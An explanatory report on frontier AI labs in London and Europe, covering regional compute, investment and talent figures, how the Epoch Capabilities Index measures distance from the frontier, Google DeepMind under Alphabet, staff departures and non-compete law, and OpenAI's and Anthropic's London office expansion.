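# Frontier AI labs in London and Europe: talent, government policy and the global balance

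## What a frontier AI lab needs and what Europe has

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time, or that has the money and staff to make a credible attempt. American companies own the leading labs, and Chinese labs come next. But Google DeepMind, which builds Google's models, has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the other two leading American companies, hire researchers there. People leaving the older labs have founded new research companies, which the press calls "neolabs", in London and Paris. The British state holds shares in one of them, and the European Union has a public programme for data centres and models.

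A model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers little by little until the model predicts text, code or images well. Training then usually continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the actions that earn a reward become more likely. Inference means running the finished model for users. Training and inference both need chips, data centres and electricity, which people in the field together call compute.

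Some companies publish the weights of their models. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Other companies keep the weights on machines they control and sell access, so their customers can lose the model overnight.

The frontier also moves quickly. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, estimates that training compute grows roughly fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a lab gets out of the same compute, about threefold. At these rates, a latecomer can match last year's best model with about a third of the compute its makers used, but needs about five times what they used to match this year's best. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, gives an example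 of coming close to a leading model with fewer resources. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small open model, nearly matches xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

### The five inputs

A lab needs researchers, compute, capital, electricity and customers. Money buys most of the others, but not all of them at short notice.

The United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), although the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. The May issue of *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, cites an Economist count in which China and the United States have the most top researchers. Europe has more trouble keeping trained people than producing them. Negele and colleagues write that it loses much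 of its best AI talent to better-funded American companies. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter that 59 European founders and scientists sent to EU leaders in October, likewise says that Europe educates many of the best, yet "too often they do their best work for foreign companies". The signatories have an interest in saying so, since they are asking for money for their own institutes and firms, but Negele and colleagues had reached the same view a year earlier.

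Compute is the input with the most statistics, and they are also the easiest to misread. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip), growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Most estimates of who has it trace back to one research institute, Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% in the first half of 2026.

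China's share depends heavily on the unit. It is about 18% by number of chips but 10% by their performance, because Chinese buyers rely on weaker ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario by a group of European analysts, gives China 11% by electrical power but only about 5% by the performance of the chips that Chinese customers own. Smuggling makes these figures more uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

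The usual estimate of Europe's share is 5%. Europe 2031 assumes this figure for the whole continent, including Britain, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. Negele and colleagues also give 5%, but the two works share authors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The January issue of MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which draws on Epoch and the US Federal Reserve, puts the EU alone at under 5%. MUFG's chart includes Britain among "other" countries, which together also account for 5%.

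A lab does not need to own any of this. Epoch AI notes that most frontier developers rent the chips they train and run their models on. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the world's total goes to uses other than the top labs' models. A European lab with enough money can therefore train a large model despite the shortage of chips in Europe, if it is willing to rent from an American company.

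A frontier lab also needs capital. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The American government's AI contracts and grants totalled $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, so private money built the American lead, at least in direct spending. *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (ciw.news, 2026) puts China's private investment at $12.4 billion, a twenty-third of the American sum. That ratio overstates the gap because it excludes the money Chinese state funds put into AI companies. According to Negele and colleagues, the EU's start-ups receive 6% of the world's AI venture funding, a figure that excludes Britain.

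Electricity supply limits how many chips a country can run. The world had about 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the start of 2026, and Europe 2031 expects the whole of Europe to have about 2 gigawatts by the end of the year. Negele and colleagues point out that power also costs significantly more in Europe than in the United States. Europe 2031 lists the Nordic countries (hydropower), France (nuclear), and Spain and Portugal (solar) as the best places for large sites. It leaves Britain off that list but forecasts at least one British site above 500 megawatts by 2031.

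Revenue from customers pays for the next training run, and the two leading American labs earn far more than anyone else. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. China has good models and a huge home market, so neither guarantees revenue on that scale. The54's signatories want European governments to act as "anchor customers" and to direct EU technology budgets to European AI suppliers.

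The table sets the regional figures side by side. A dash means that the source gives no number for that place.

| Measure | United States | China | EU or Europe | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022, as of October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | within the remaining 18% | within the remaining 18% |
| AI compute, 2025–26 estimate (MUFG) | 75% | 15% | EU under 5% | within the 5% for other countries |
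| Power of AI data centres, 2026 (Europe 2031) | – | about 11% of the world | about 2 GW by year's end | within Europe's 2 GW |
| Private AI investment, 2025 (ciw.news) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | – | – |
| Share of AI venture funding, 2025 (Negele and colleagues) | – | – | EU 6% | – |
| AI revenue, October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together = 100 (Epoch AI) | 100 | about 10 (six firms) | – | – |

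### What "located in Europe" can mean

The AI Index's count of "notable" models, those with a large influence on the field, also shows why a table by country can mislead. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, by Data Party THU, gives the 2025 count as 50 for the United States, 31 for China, and one each for France and Britain. Google alone released twelve. At most one of those can be in the British column, although the division of Google that builds its models has its headquarters in London. The index credits each model to its company's home country, which is a valid way to count but doesn't show where the skilled people are.

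A lab can be in Europe in five senses:

1. Its researchers work there.
2. Its headquarters is there.
3. Europeans own its shares.
4. The compute it uses stands there.
5. European law, and no other government's, can stop the company from training or selling its models.

Published figures are usually based on one of these, without much discussion. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) assigns a model to the place of its authors' main organisation. The Economist counts researchers by where they work. Epoch AI went by the location of the machines when it put three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in the United States in May 2025, but its 71% for the five American companies is based on who owns the chips.

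The five can be in different countries because different people decide them, for different reasons. Researchers settle where they have colleagues, families and visas. Founders choose a headquarters partly to suit investors, and shares go to whoever invests. Companies build data centres where power is available and they can connect to the grid soon, since researchers can start training runs on machines in another country.

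In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) mapped 137 elements of the AI supply chain, from materials to finished services, and found the same split across the whole industry. Swiss-headquartered companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip assembly and testing. A government's options depend partly on whether its country is home to the companies or the activities, though Liu and Turobov add that neither gives it control by itself.

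Whose law can stop a company is the hardest question to answer from its location. A lab could have its staff and registered office in London, most of its shares in the hands of American funds, and its training runs on American chips in a Norwegian data centre operated by an American cloud company. Britain can regulate the company and Norway the data centre. The United States can order the cloud company to stop serving the lab, or use export controls (legal restrictions on supplying a technology to foreigners) to cut off its chips. The funds can sell the lab. It is British in the sense most people use, since its staff and office are in London, but a decision in Washington could still stop its work.

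### Measuring distance from the frontier

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, or tests, into one scale that can be used to judge whether a lab is near the frontier or a year behind. A single benchmark doesn't last long enough for this, because the best models reach the top marks within one to three years, and after that the test no longer separates them.

It works by overlap. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test. The middling model links the two tests, so the old and new models can go on the same scale without ever having taken the same test. For each benchmark Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which in its standard form is

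expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and a the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half marks. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and as together from every result it has, and requires at least four benchmarks before it gives a model a score. Doing well on hard tests raises a score most.

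Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch, when the index began, five extra points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of software task a model could complete, as measured by the testing organisation METR. If that still holds, a model 14 points ahead of another can handle tasks about seven times as long.

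OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the record at 169 until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 according to the 11 November issue of Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. In September, Epoch estimated that the record had typically risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

The other commonly used index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. It combines nine sets of tests on its own scale, so its scores do not convert into ECI points. O'Shei (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 also leads this index, with a score of 65.

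As of December 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, are roughly level at the top of the ECI, followed by models from Chinese labs. Negele and colleagues found in 2025 that European models were six to twelve months behind both American and Chinese ones.

That last figure is a capability lag, the time between the first model anywhere to reach a given score and a given lab's first model to do so. For example, if a lab's best model scores 160 on release and the record is 174, the gap is 14 points. If the record has been rising by about 14 points a year, the lab is about a year behind.

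This method is quick but rather crude, because the record score does not rise at a steady rate. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 150. Fable 5.2 reached 174 fifteen months later, a rise of about 19 points a year, and at that rate 14 points take about nine months instead of twelve. The better method, which needs no estimate of the rate, is to find the first model anywhere that scored 160 and count the months from its release to the release of the lab's own model. If that earlier model came out on 1 March 2026 (the date, like the lab, is invented), the lag is nine months.

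Even then, an estimate of the lag is accurate to within a few months at best, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, which shifts the scores. Lee initially gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by November Epoch had raised it to 169. At 14 points a year, that three-point change equals about two and a half months.

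A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of every other model in mathematics but behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a newer benchmark of professional work in eleven fields, but still finds it poor at software. Specialised labs fare worse still, because a model that is excellent in one field and ordinary elsewhere gets a low ECI. Several of the new labs are trying to build something other than a general-purpose chatbot, so a poor score, or none, would be little guide to their abilities.

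Developers can also train their models to do well on the tests. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more than others. If so, those models are further behind than they appear from their scores, which matters for Europe and China, where open weights are common. Some results come from the developers' own reports, though Epoch adds results from its own and independent tests to limit the bias. Google DeepMind funded and co-wrote the research paper behind the index, which ranks Google's models. Epoch owns the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can check the calculations.

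Neither headline score accounts for price or speed. According to O'Shei, Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to earn its score of 65 from Artificial Analysis. Many customers would choose a weaker model that answers immediately. A record score also doesn't mean that a model can do a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own office, and none, including the two leaders, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

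## Google DeepMind, a London lab owned by an American company

Google DeepMind, the London lab behind Google's Gemini models, is wholly owned by Alphabet, Google's American parent company. Google bought the lab in 2014, just over three years after it was founded, so there are now twelve years of evidence about how a European lab fares under an American owner.

### From start-up to Google's main AI lab

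Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. It was incorporated on 23 September, according to the official register, Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Hassabis had earned a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London (UCL) and met Legg in the university's Gatsby unit, which studies the mathematics of learning in brains and machines. David Silver, one of the first employees, is still a professor at UCL, according to Kahn's *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026). The founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean a system that can match people at most mental tasks. They believed reinforcement learning would get them there, and began with a program that taught itself to play old Atari video games.

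A research company like DeepMind has nothing to sell for years. Much of its early money came from abroad, including from the American fund Founders Fund and Elon Musk, so foreigners owned part of it well before Google bought the whole company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Facebook had also shown interest, so the most likely other buyer was American too.

The founders sold DeepMind to Google to get capital and compute. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, credits Google's cash with letting DeepMind's scientists do open-ended research without much concern for revenue. Google also had larger data centres than any start-up could rent or build at the time.

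Hassabis wanted the lab to stay in London, and Google agreed. The founders also obtained an ethics board and a promise that no military would use their technology. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it legally binds Google to keep the lab in London, or for how long. According to the encyclopedia article *Google DeepMind*, Google and DeepMind both refused to reveal who sat on the ethics board. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

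DeepMind's leaders spent years trying to win back some of the control they had sold. They asked for a separate legal structure, like those used by non-profit groups, so that one company's shareholders would not control a very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks that year without agreeing. DeepMind had little to bargain with because Alphabet was paying for everything. The lab burned through $649 million in 2019, according to ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*.

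In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI's ChatGPT caught Google unprepared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its Californian AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merged lab released the first Gemini model that December. By August 2026 the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users, and Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google" in a memo to staff that Google published (Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Since the merger, Google DeepMind has had many staff in California as well as London, and outsiders can't tell how much each group has contributed to Gemini.

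### Where the lab is now

The lab is partly British, judging by where its researchers work. It had around 2,000 people in Britain in early 2026, according to *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles* in the newspaper City AM. The British company's accounts can't confirm this round figure because other Alphabet companies employ the staff. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, gives a range of 1,000 to 2,000.

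The lab's headquarters is also in London, but Gemini is no longer managed from there. In June 2025 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, was about to move from London to California, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Oversight of Gemini moved with him, according to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026). On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nobody replaced him as chief executive. Kavukcuoglu now runs the lab as a senior vice president, in charge of Gemini's development and the Gemini app, and reports to Pichai. Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, both in California, therefore decide what to release and when, while Hassabis advises from London.

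Google disputes that power has moved. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research. Even if this is true, decisions about Gemini's releases could still be made at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

Alphabet owns all of DeepMind's shares. The best public evidence about the lab's compute is in DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. The British company's tangible assets were worth £176,000, less than the price of a few AI servers. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 0.85 megawatts, whereas a frontier training run takes tens or hundreds of megawatts. So the training happens elsewhere, on Google's chips in Google's data centres. Google does not publish which sites it uses for a given model, but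 most of its data centres are in the United States, so most of the training probably happens there.

Several governments have different powers over the lab. Britain has authority over the London company and its workplace. After the Pentagon deal, a group of London staff began a union drive, the first formal attempt at any frontier lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily, but British law lets a union apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order an employer to bargain. Britain and the EU can also regulate what Google sells to their residents. Only the United States has direct authority over the parent company, its executives and most of its machines. If Washington forbade Google to supply a Gemini model abroad, having 2,000 researchers in London would not keep the model available there.

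### The departures of 2026

Several of the lab's best-known people left this year. In June, Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI. The same week, John Jumper went to Anthropic. He had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Two more of AlphaFold's creators soon followed him. On the day Hassabis stepped back, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean left with three colleagues to found a company, Discovery Loop. One of them, Oriol Vinyals, had led Gemini's technical work with Dean, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026). Google told Axios that Dean's departure was unrelated to Hassabis's decision (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Alphabet is an investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*,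 2026).

A few famous researchers are weak evidence about a lab with thousands of staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports broader data from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to follow 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. DeepMind hired about twelve of these specialists for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind's share of all such hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26.

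The last figure sounds worse than it is. If total hiring in the region had grown 2.6-fold, DeepMind's share would have fallen that far even if it had hired as many people as before, and several rivals opened or enlarged European offices in those years. DeepMind is also still growing, since it hires two people for each one it loses. But that ratio doesn't measure the quality of the people who leave. Thirteen of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left, and language model specialists make up a larger share of leavers (19.2%) than of new arrivals (15.6%).

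Current and former staff told Nolan that people leave because of cash offers from rivals, the hope of getting rich on shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public, sixty-hour weeks, and frustration at being behind. The lab has also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers, which matters to people who joined to do science. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned over the Pentagon contract.

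In August there seemed to be strong evidence that the lab was struggling. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and engineers blamed managers for neglecting coding. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Google's best released model ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. Some observers saw the reshuffle as a symptom of these problems. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought it meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day, and Mallaby made the same point to the press (赵, in *研究老臣离任、整合DeepMind！谷歌AI战略巨变，专注大模型业务*).

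The models have since improved a great deal. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Carbon, then open only to selected users, first on its index (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). It ranked Gemini 4 Neon, released three weeks later, third, behind the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). A collapsing lab would be unlikely to achieve these results, but they don't show whether the departures did harm. Google began training Gemini 4 before August, when some of the leavers were still there, so any damage would appear in the models of 2027.

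### Where the leavers go, and the contracts that slow them

Former DeepMind staff run or helped found several other European labs. Silver left in January to run Ineffable Intelligence, a new London lab with the British state as a shareholder. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues had joined him as "cofounders" by September. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, a Paris company building its own models and data centres, worked in DeepMind's Paris office. H Company, also in Paris, had four DeepMind researchers among its five founders, and Simon Kohl, who had worked on AlphaFold, founded Latent Labs in London to design proteins. But two other DeepMind veterans, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in the United States.

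People who leave London labs often cannot start their next job immediately because their contracts include a notice period and a non-compete clause. During the notice period they are still employees, and the employer may put them on garden leave, with full pay but no work and no access to company secrets. The non-compete clause then bars them from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after their employment ends. At DeepMind, ordinary researchers on Gemini often have six-month restrictions and senior ones up to a year, according to TechSpot. Google says it uses non-compete clauses selectively and in line with the market.

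A researcher with three months' notice and a six-month non-compete who resigns on 1 January leaves the job on 31 March and is free to join a competitor after 30 September. Many contracts subtract garden leave from the non-compete, so a researcher who spends the whole notice period on leave is free after 30 June. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. Even six months is a long time in a field where Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn.

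Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that English law treats a non-compete as void for restraint of trade unless the employer shows that it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, length and area. But few people want to test that against Google in court, and the government worries that employees obey clauses a judge would strike down. California does not enforce non-competes, and since 2024 its law has treated them as void even when the employee signed elsewhere. A London researcher may therefore find it easier to join a rival in San Francisco than one in London, although an English court could still try to stop them.

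In 2023 the previous government proposed a three-month cap on non-compete clauses but never legislated for it, according to Blake Morgan's *Non-compete clauses in employment contracts under review*. In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade (2025) published a working paper with options including a complete ban, a time limit, and a ban below a certain salary. It took comments until 18 February 2026 and appears to have announced no decision since. The competition regulator, the CMA (2026), prefers a ban for lower earners and a legal time limit for everyone else.

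The time limit matters most to AI labs. One suggested salary threshold for a ban on non-competes is £125,140, according to Global Workplace Insider's *Government consults on major reform of non-compete clauses* (2025). Senior AI engineers at Google in Britain can receive packages of well over £1 million, so a ban below that threshold would free few of the people a new London lab most wants to hire.

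### Did Britain lose DeepMind?

DeepMind's jobs stayed in Britain after an American company bought it. Alphabet companies charged the British company £1.01 billion for staff in 2024, according to FutureSearch. Spread over 2,000 people, that would be about £500,000 each. Most of the pay at that level is taxable at 45%, so the Treasury probably collects several times more from DeepMind's payroll than from its profits, on which the tax charge was £57 million.

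The value of the training and the spillovers is harder to measure. London has a large group of people who know how to build frontier models, and most of them learned at Google's expense. The lab gave £3.9 million to academic causes in 2024, down from £14.4 million the year before. In December 2025 it also signed a partnership with the British government on science and clean energy that gives British scientists priority access to some of its tools (Kahn, 2025, *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*).

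Britain gave up the profits from Gemini, which go to Alphabet's shareholders. The London company gets a fee from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research at cost plus a margin, about 19% in 2024. These payments made up all of its £1,325 million turnover that year, so its profit of £174 million after tax doesn't measure what Gemini earns. Its turnover fell by £202 million in 2024, even as Google was putting Gemini into more products.

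Britain also gave up control, as the Pentagon contract shows most clearly. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, but the contract stood. An independent British company's own board would have decided whether to sign, though it might have made the same choice.

It is uncertain whether DeepMind could have reached the frontier without the sale, but its accounts suggest that funding the work would have been difficult. In 2019 it spent £473 million on staff alone, more than Google had paid for the company five years earlier. At the end of 2024 it still had an accumulated deficit of £559 million, after Alphabet had put in £1.1 billion of capital. Silver was able to raise $1.1 billion in London in 2026 for a company a few months old, but in 2014 no investor in Europe was offering anything close to that for research with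 no product.

OpenAI is the best comparison. It began in 2015 with donors' money and no corporate owner, and by 2019 it needed a billion dollars from Microsoft. If DeepMind had not been sold, it would probably have had to make a similar deal with an American cloud company at about the same time. It might then have kept its own board, a majority of the votes and the right to sell its own models. But five more years of scarce money could have kept it from building AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and made the lab famous. Or Google could have hired its researchers one by one.

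### How Britain would treat the sale today

In 2014 ministers had almost no means of stopping Google from buying DeepMind. They could normally intervene only in mergers above a certain turnover or market share, and DeepMind had hardly any revenue. The National Security and Investment Act 2021, in force since January 2022, removed those thresholds.

Anyone who wants to buy more than 25% of a company active in one of seventeen sensitive fields must now notify the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval is void. Artificial intelligence is one of the fields, but the 2021 regulations define it narrowly, as AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. DeepMind, which was known for AI that played Atari games when Google bought it, might have argued that it fell outside this definition. Ministers could still have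 reviewed the purchase under these rules, because they can call in a deal in any field if they suspect a risk to national security. They have 30 working days after notification to decide whether to call in a deal, another 30 for the full assessment, and 45 more if they need them. They can then clear the deal, attach conditions or block it.

Ministers could intervene only on national security grounds, so they could not block the sale just because the profits would go to California. The most likely outcome is approval with conditions, such as keeping certain research and staff in Britain, because the buyer would be a large company from Britain's closest ally. The requirement that the lab stay in London, which Hassabis had secured by private agreement, would then be a legal order, with fines and prison sentences for breaking it.

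However, blocking the sale under the Act would have left DeepMind still looking for money. Ministers also cannot use the Act on the company now, because it does not cover deals made before 12 November 2020, and neither a new reporting line to Mountain View nor a researcher's resignation counts as an acquisition.

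## OpenAI and Anthropic in London, and the argument from talent

OpenAI and Anthropic have each leased a London office with far more desks than they had staff in the city when they signed. Google got its London lab by buying an existing company. OpenAI and Anthropic are instead hiring people individually, and both give British talent as a main reason for coming.

OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023. In February 2026 it announced that London would become its largest research hub outside America. It had about 30 researchers there at the time, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US*, and set no target for how many more it would hire. Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026) gives the figure as "over 30 employees". That is probably a mistake, since OpenAI's British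 company had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). In April, when it had around 200 staff in the city, OpenAI leased its first permanent London office, at King's Cross. The office has room for 544 people and will open in 2027, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

Anthropic announced its own move the same week, to a building near Euston station with space for about 800. It had just over 200 people in London. Pip White, who runs its business in the region, said around 60 of them were AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026) calls the same 60 "AI researchers", so some of them may not work on safety.

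Researchers are a minority in both offices, about 15% at OpenAI and 30% at Anthropic. If the companies fill every new desk and keep the same mix, together they will have roughly 320 researchers in London. Google DeepMind has about 2,000 staff in Britain, though not all of them are researchers. The 15% figure probably understates OpenAI's technical work because it leaves out engineers, who do much of the work of training a model. OpenAI's British company reported research and development costs of £117.8 million in 2025, equal to 45% of its administrative expenses.

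Some of OpenAI's work in London is part of its core business. According to ITPro's *'A huge vote of confidence'*, the company says its London team contributed to its GPT-5.2 model and its coding assistant Codex, and that London researchers will "own key components" of model development. Tech.eu lists these components as data, evaluation, alignment and reliability. OpenAI has also recruited in London for the team that trains its flagship models, according to its job advertisement *Researcher, Training*.

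### The office boom

The two leases are part of a much wider expansion by American firms in London. Constantin (2026), in *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why*, reports that the coding company Cursor, the video company Runway, Databricks and Salesforce are also taking on space or staff. Replit, another coding company, opened its first foreign office in September, at King's Cross, as Koopman (2026) reports in *AI firms double London office space as tech boom fuels property demand*.

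Property brokers disagree about how large the boom is. The table shows how many square feet AI firms leased in London. The middle row comes from CBRE's *Central London Office Take-Up Rises in Q2 as AI Occupiers Drive Demand* (2026), and the last row comes from Knight Frank, as reported in IREI's *AI firms lease more London office space* (2026).

| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantin | 130,000 | 211,000 | 565,000 (January to April) |
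| CBRE | – | 317,979 | 705,371 (January to June) |
| IREI | – | 500,000 | 661,068 (January to June) |

The 2025 figures differ by a factor of more than two, presumably because the brokers define "AI firms" differently. In all three counts, AI firms leased more space in the first months of 2026 than in the whole of 2025. The space leased in the first half of 2026 was 2.2 times the 2025 total according to CBRE, but only 1.3 times according to Knight Frank.

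Anthropic's 158,500 square feet and OpenAI's 95,500 made up 56% of the AI space that CBRE counted in the second quarter, so two decisions account for much of the boom. Companies also lease the space they expect to need, and Anthropic could take years to fill 800 desks, or sublet some of them.

### Four steps from talent to labs

The argument that talent explains all this has four steps:

1. AI researchers cluster, because they learn from one another and employers go where the candidates are.
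2. Many researchers in London will not move to California, so a company that wants them must open an office there.
3. Universities nearby keep supplying more.
4. Each new lab makes the city safer to settle in, since someone who leaves one job can find another without moving house.

The fourth step strengthens the first, so if the argument is right, the cluster should keep growing without further help.

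Almost half of AI firms' London leases are around King's Cross and Euston, which have good links to Cambridge and to London's universities (Low, *London AI office space leases rise tenfold in year*). Google DeepMind and Meta are there too. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost of nearby University College London, told WIRED that the cluster "didn't emerge from a planning document" but grew because serious researchers and companies gathered there (*Anthropic Plots Major London Expansion*). It most plausibly began with DeepMind. Zeki's recruitment data fit this account, since Anthropic and OpenAI together hired about two in five of the specialists who left DeepMind in the past year. But the data cover all of DeepMind's offices, so they don't show how many of the moves happened within London.

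It is harder to establish whether researchers refuse to move. Stanford HAI's figures imply that the flow of AI scholars to the United States had already dropped by almost half before it collapsed in the last year. Fewer arrivals could mean that people prefer to stay where they are, or that they can't get in. Negele and colleagues also found that many still go.

OpenAI's wage bill is better evidence for this step. Its British staff cost about £2.3 million each in 2025, including shares. OpenAI probably pays this much because it wants particular people who live in or near London, or who would rather move there than to California. A company looking for cheap labour would not pay that, and one that could persuade the same people to move to San Francisco would have less reason to rent a building for them in London.

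The evidence for the universities' role is thinner. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, cited Britain's universities when he announced the research hub, but companies usually praise their hosts on such occasions. In GB News' *UK set for jobs boost*, Jonathan Black, who directs Oxford University's careers service, said that the supply of technical graduates and the demand for them were both rising "even within a year". A doctorate takes three or four years, so the universities can't have trained many people in response to the 2026 boom. For now the new offices must recruit mostly from other employers or from abroad.

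London is a safer career choice for researchers now that they have more employers to choose from than when DeepMind did about half of the region's specialist hiring. But this helps less if they are bound by a non-compete clause. California refuses to enforce these clauses, which helps researchers in San Francisco move between employers.

Research talent also cannot explain most of the jobs, since between 70% and 85% of the people in these offices are not researchers. Many of them sell to or support business customers. Anthropic needs salespeople near the City's banks whether or not UCL produces good doctoral students. Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told The National that Britain also attracts technology companies through its lower corporation tax. This seems a weak reason, because Britain's main rate is 25%, the same as France's, and Ireland's is much lower.

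### London against Paris, Zurich, Munich and Dublin

London has attracted 86 foreign investment projects related to AI since the start of 2025, compared with 28 for Paris, in second place, according to Koopman. The figures come from the fDi Markets database via Opportunity London, which promotes investment in the city. Chris Vydra, a director at CBRE who lets offices in London, also said that AI firms "come to London first", before Berlin or Paris (City AM's *Tech firms sign for 400,000 sq ft of London office space*). A lead of three to one is too large to put down to promotion, although a "project" can be anything from a research lab to a sales desk.

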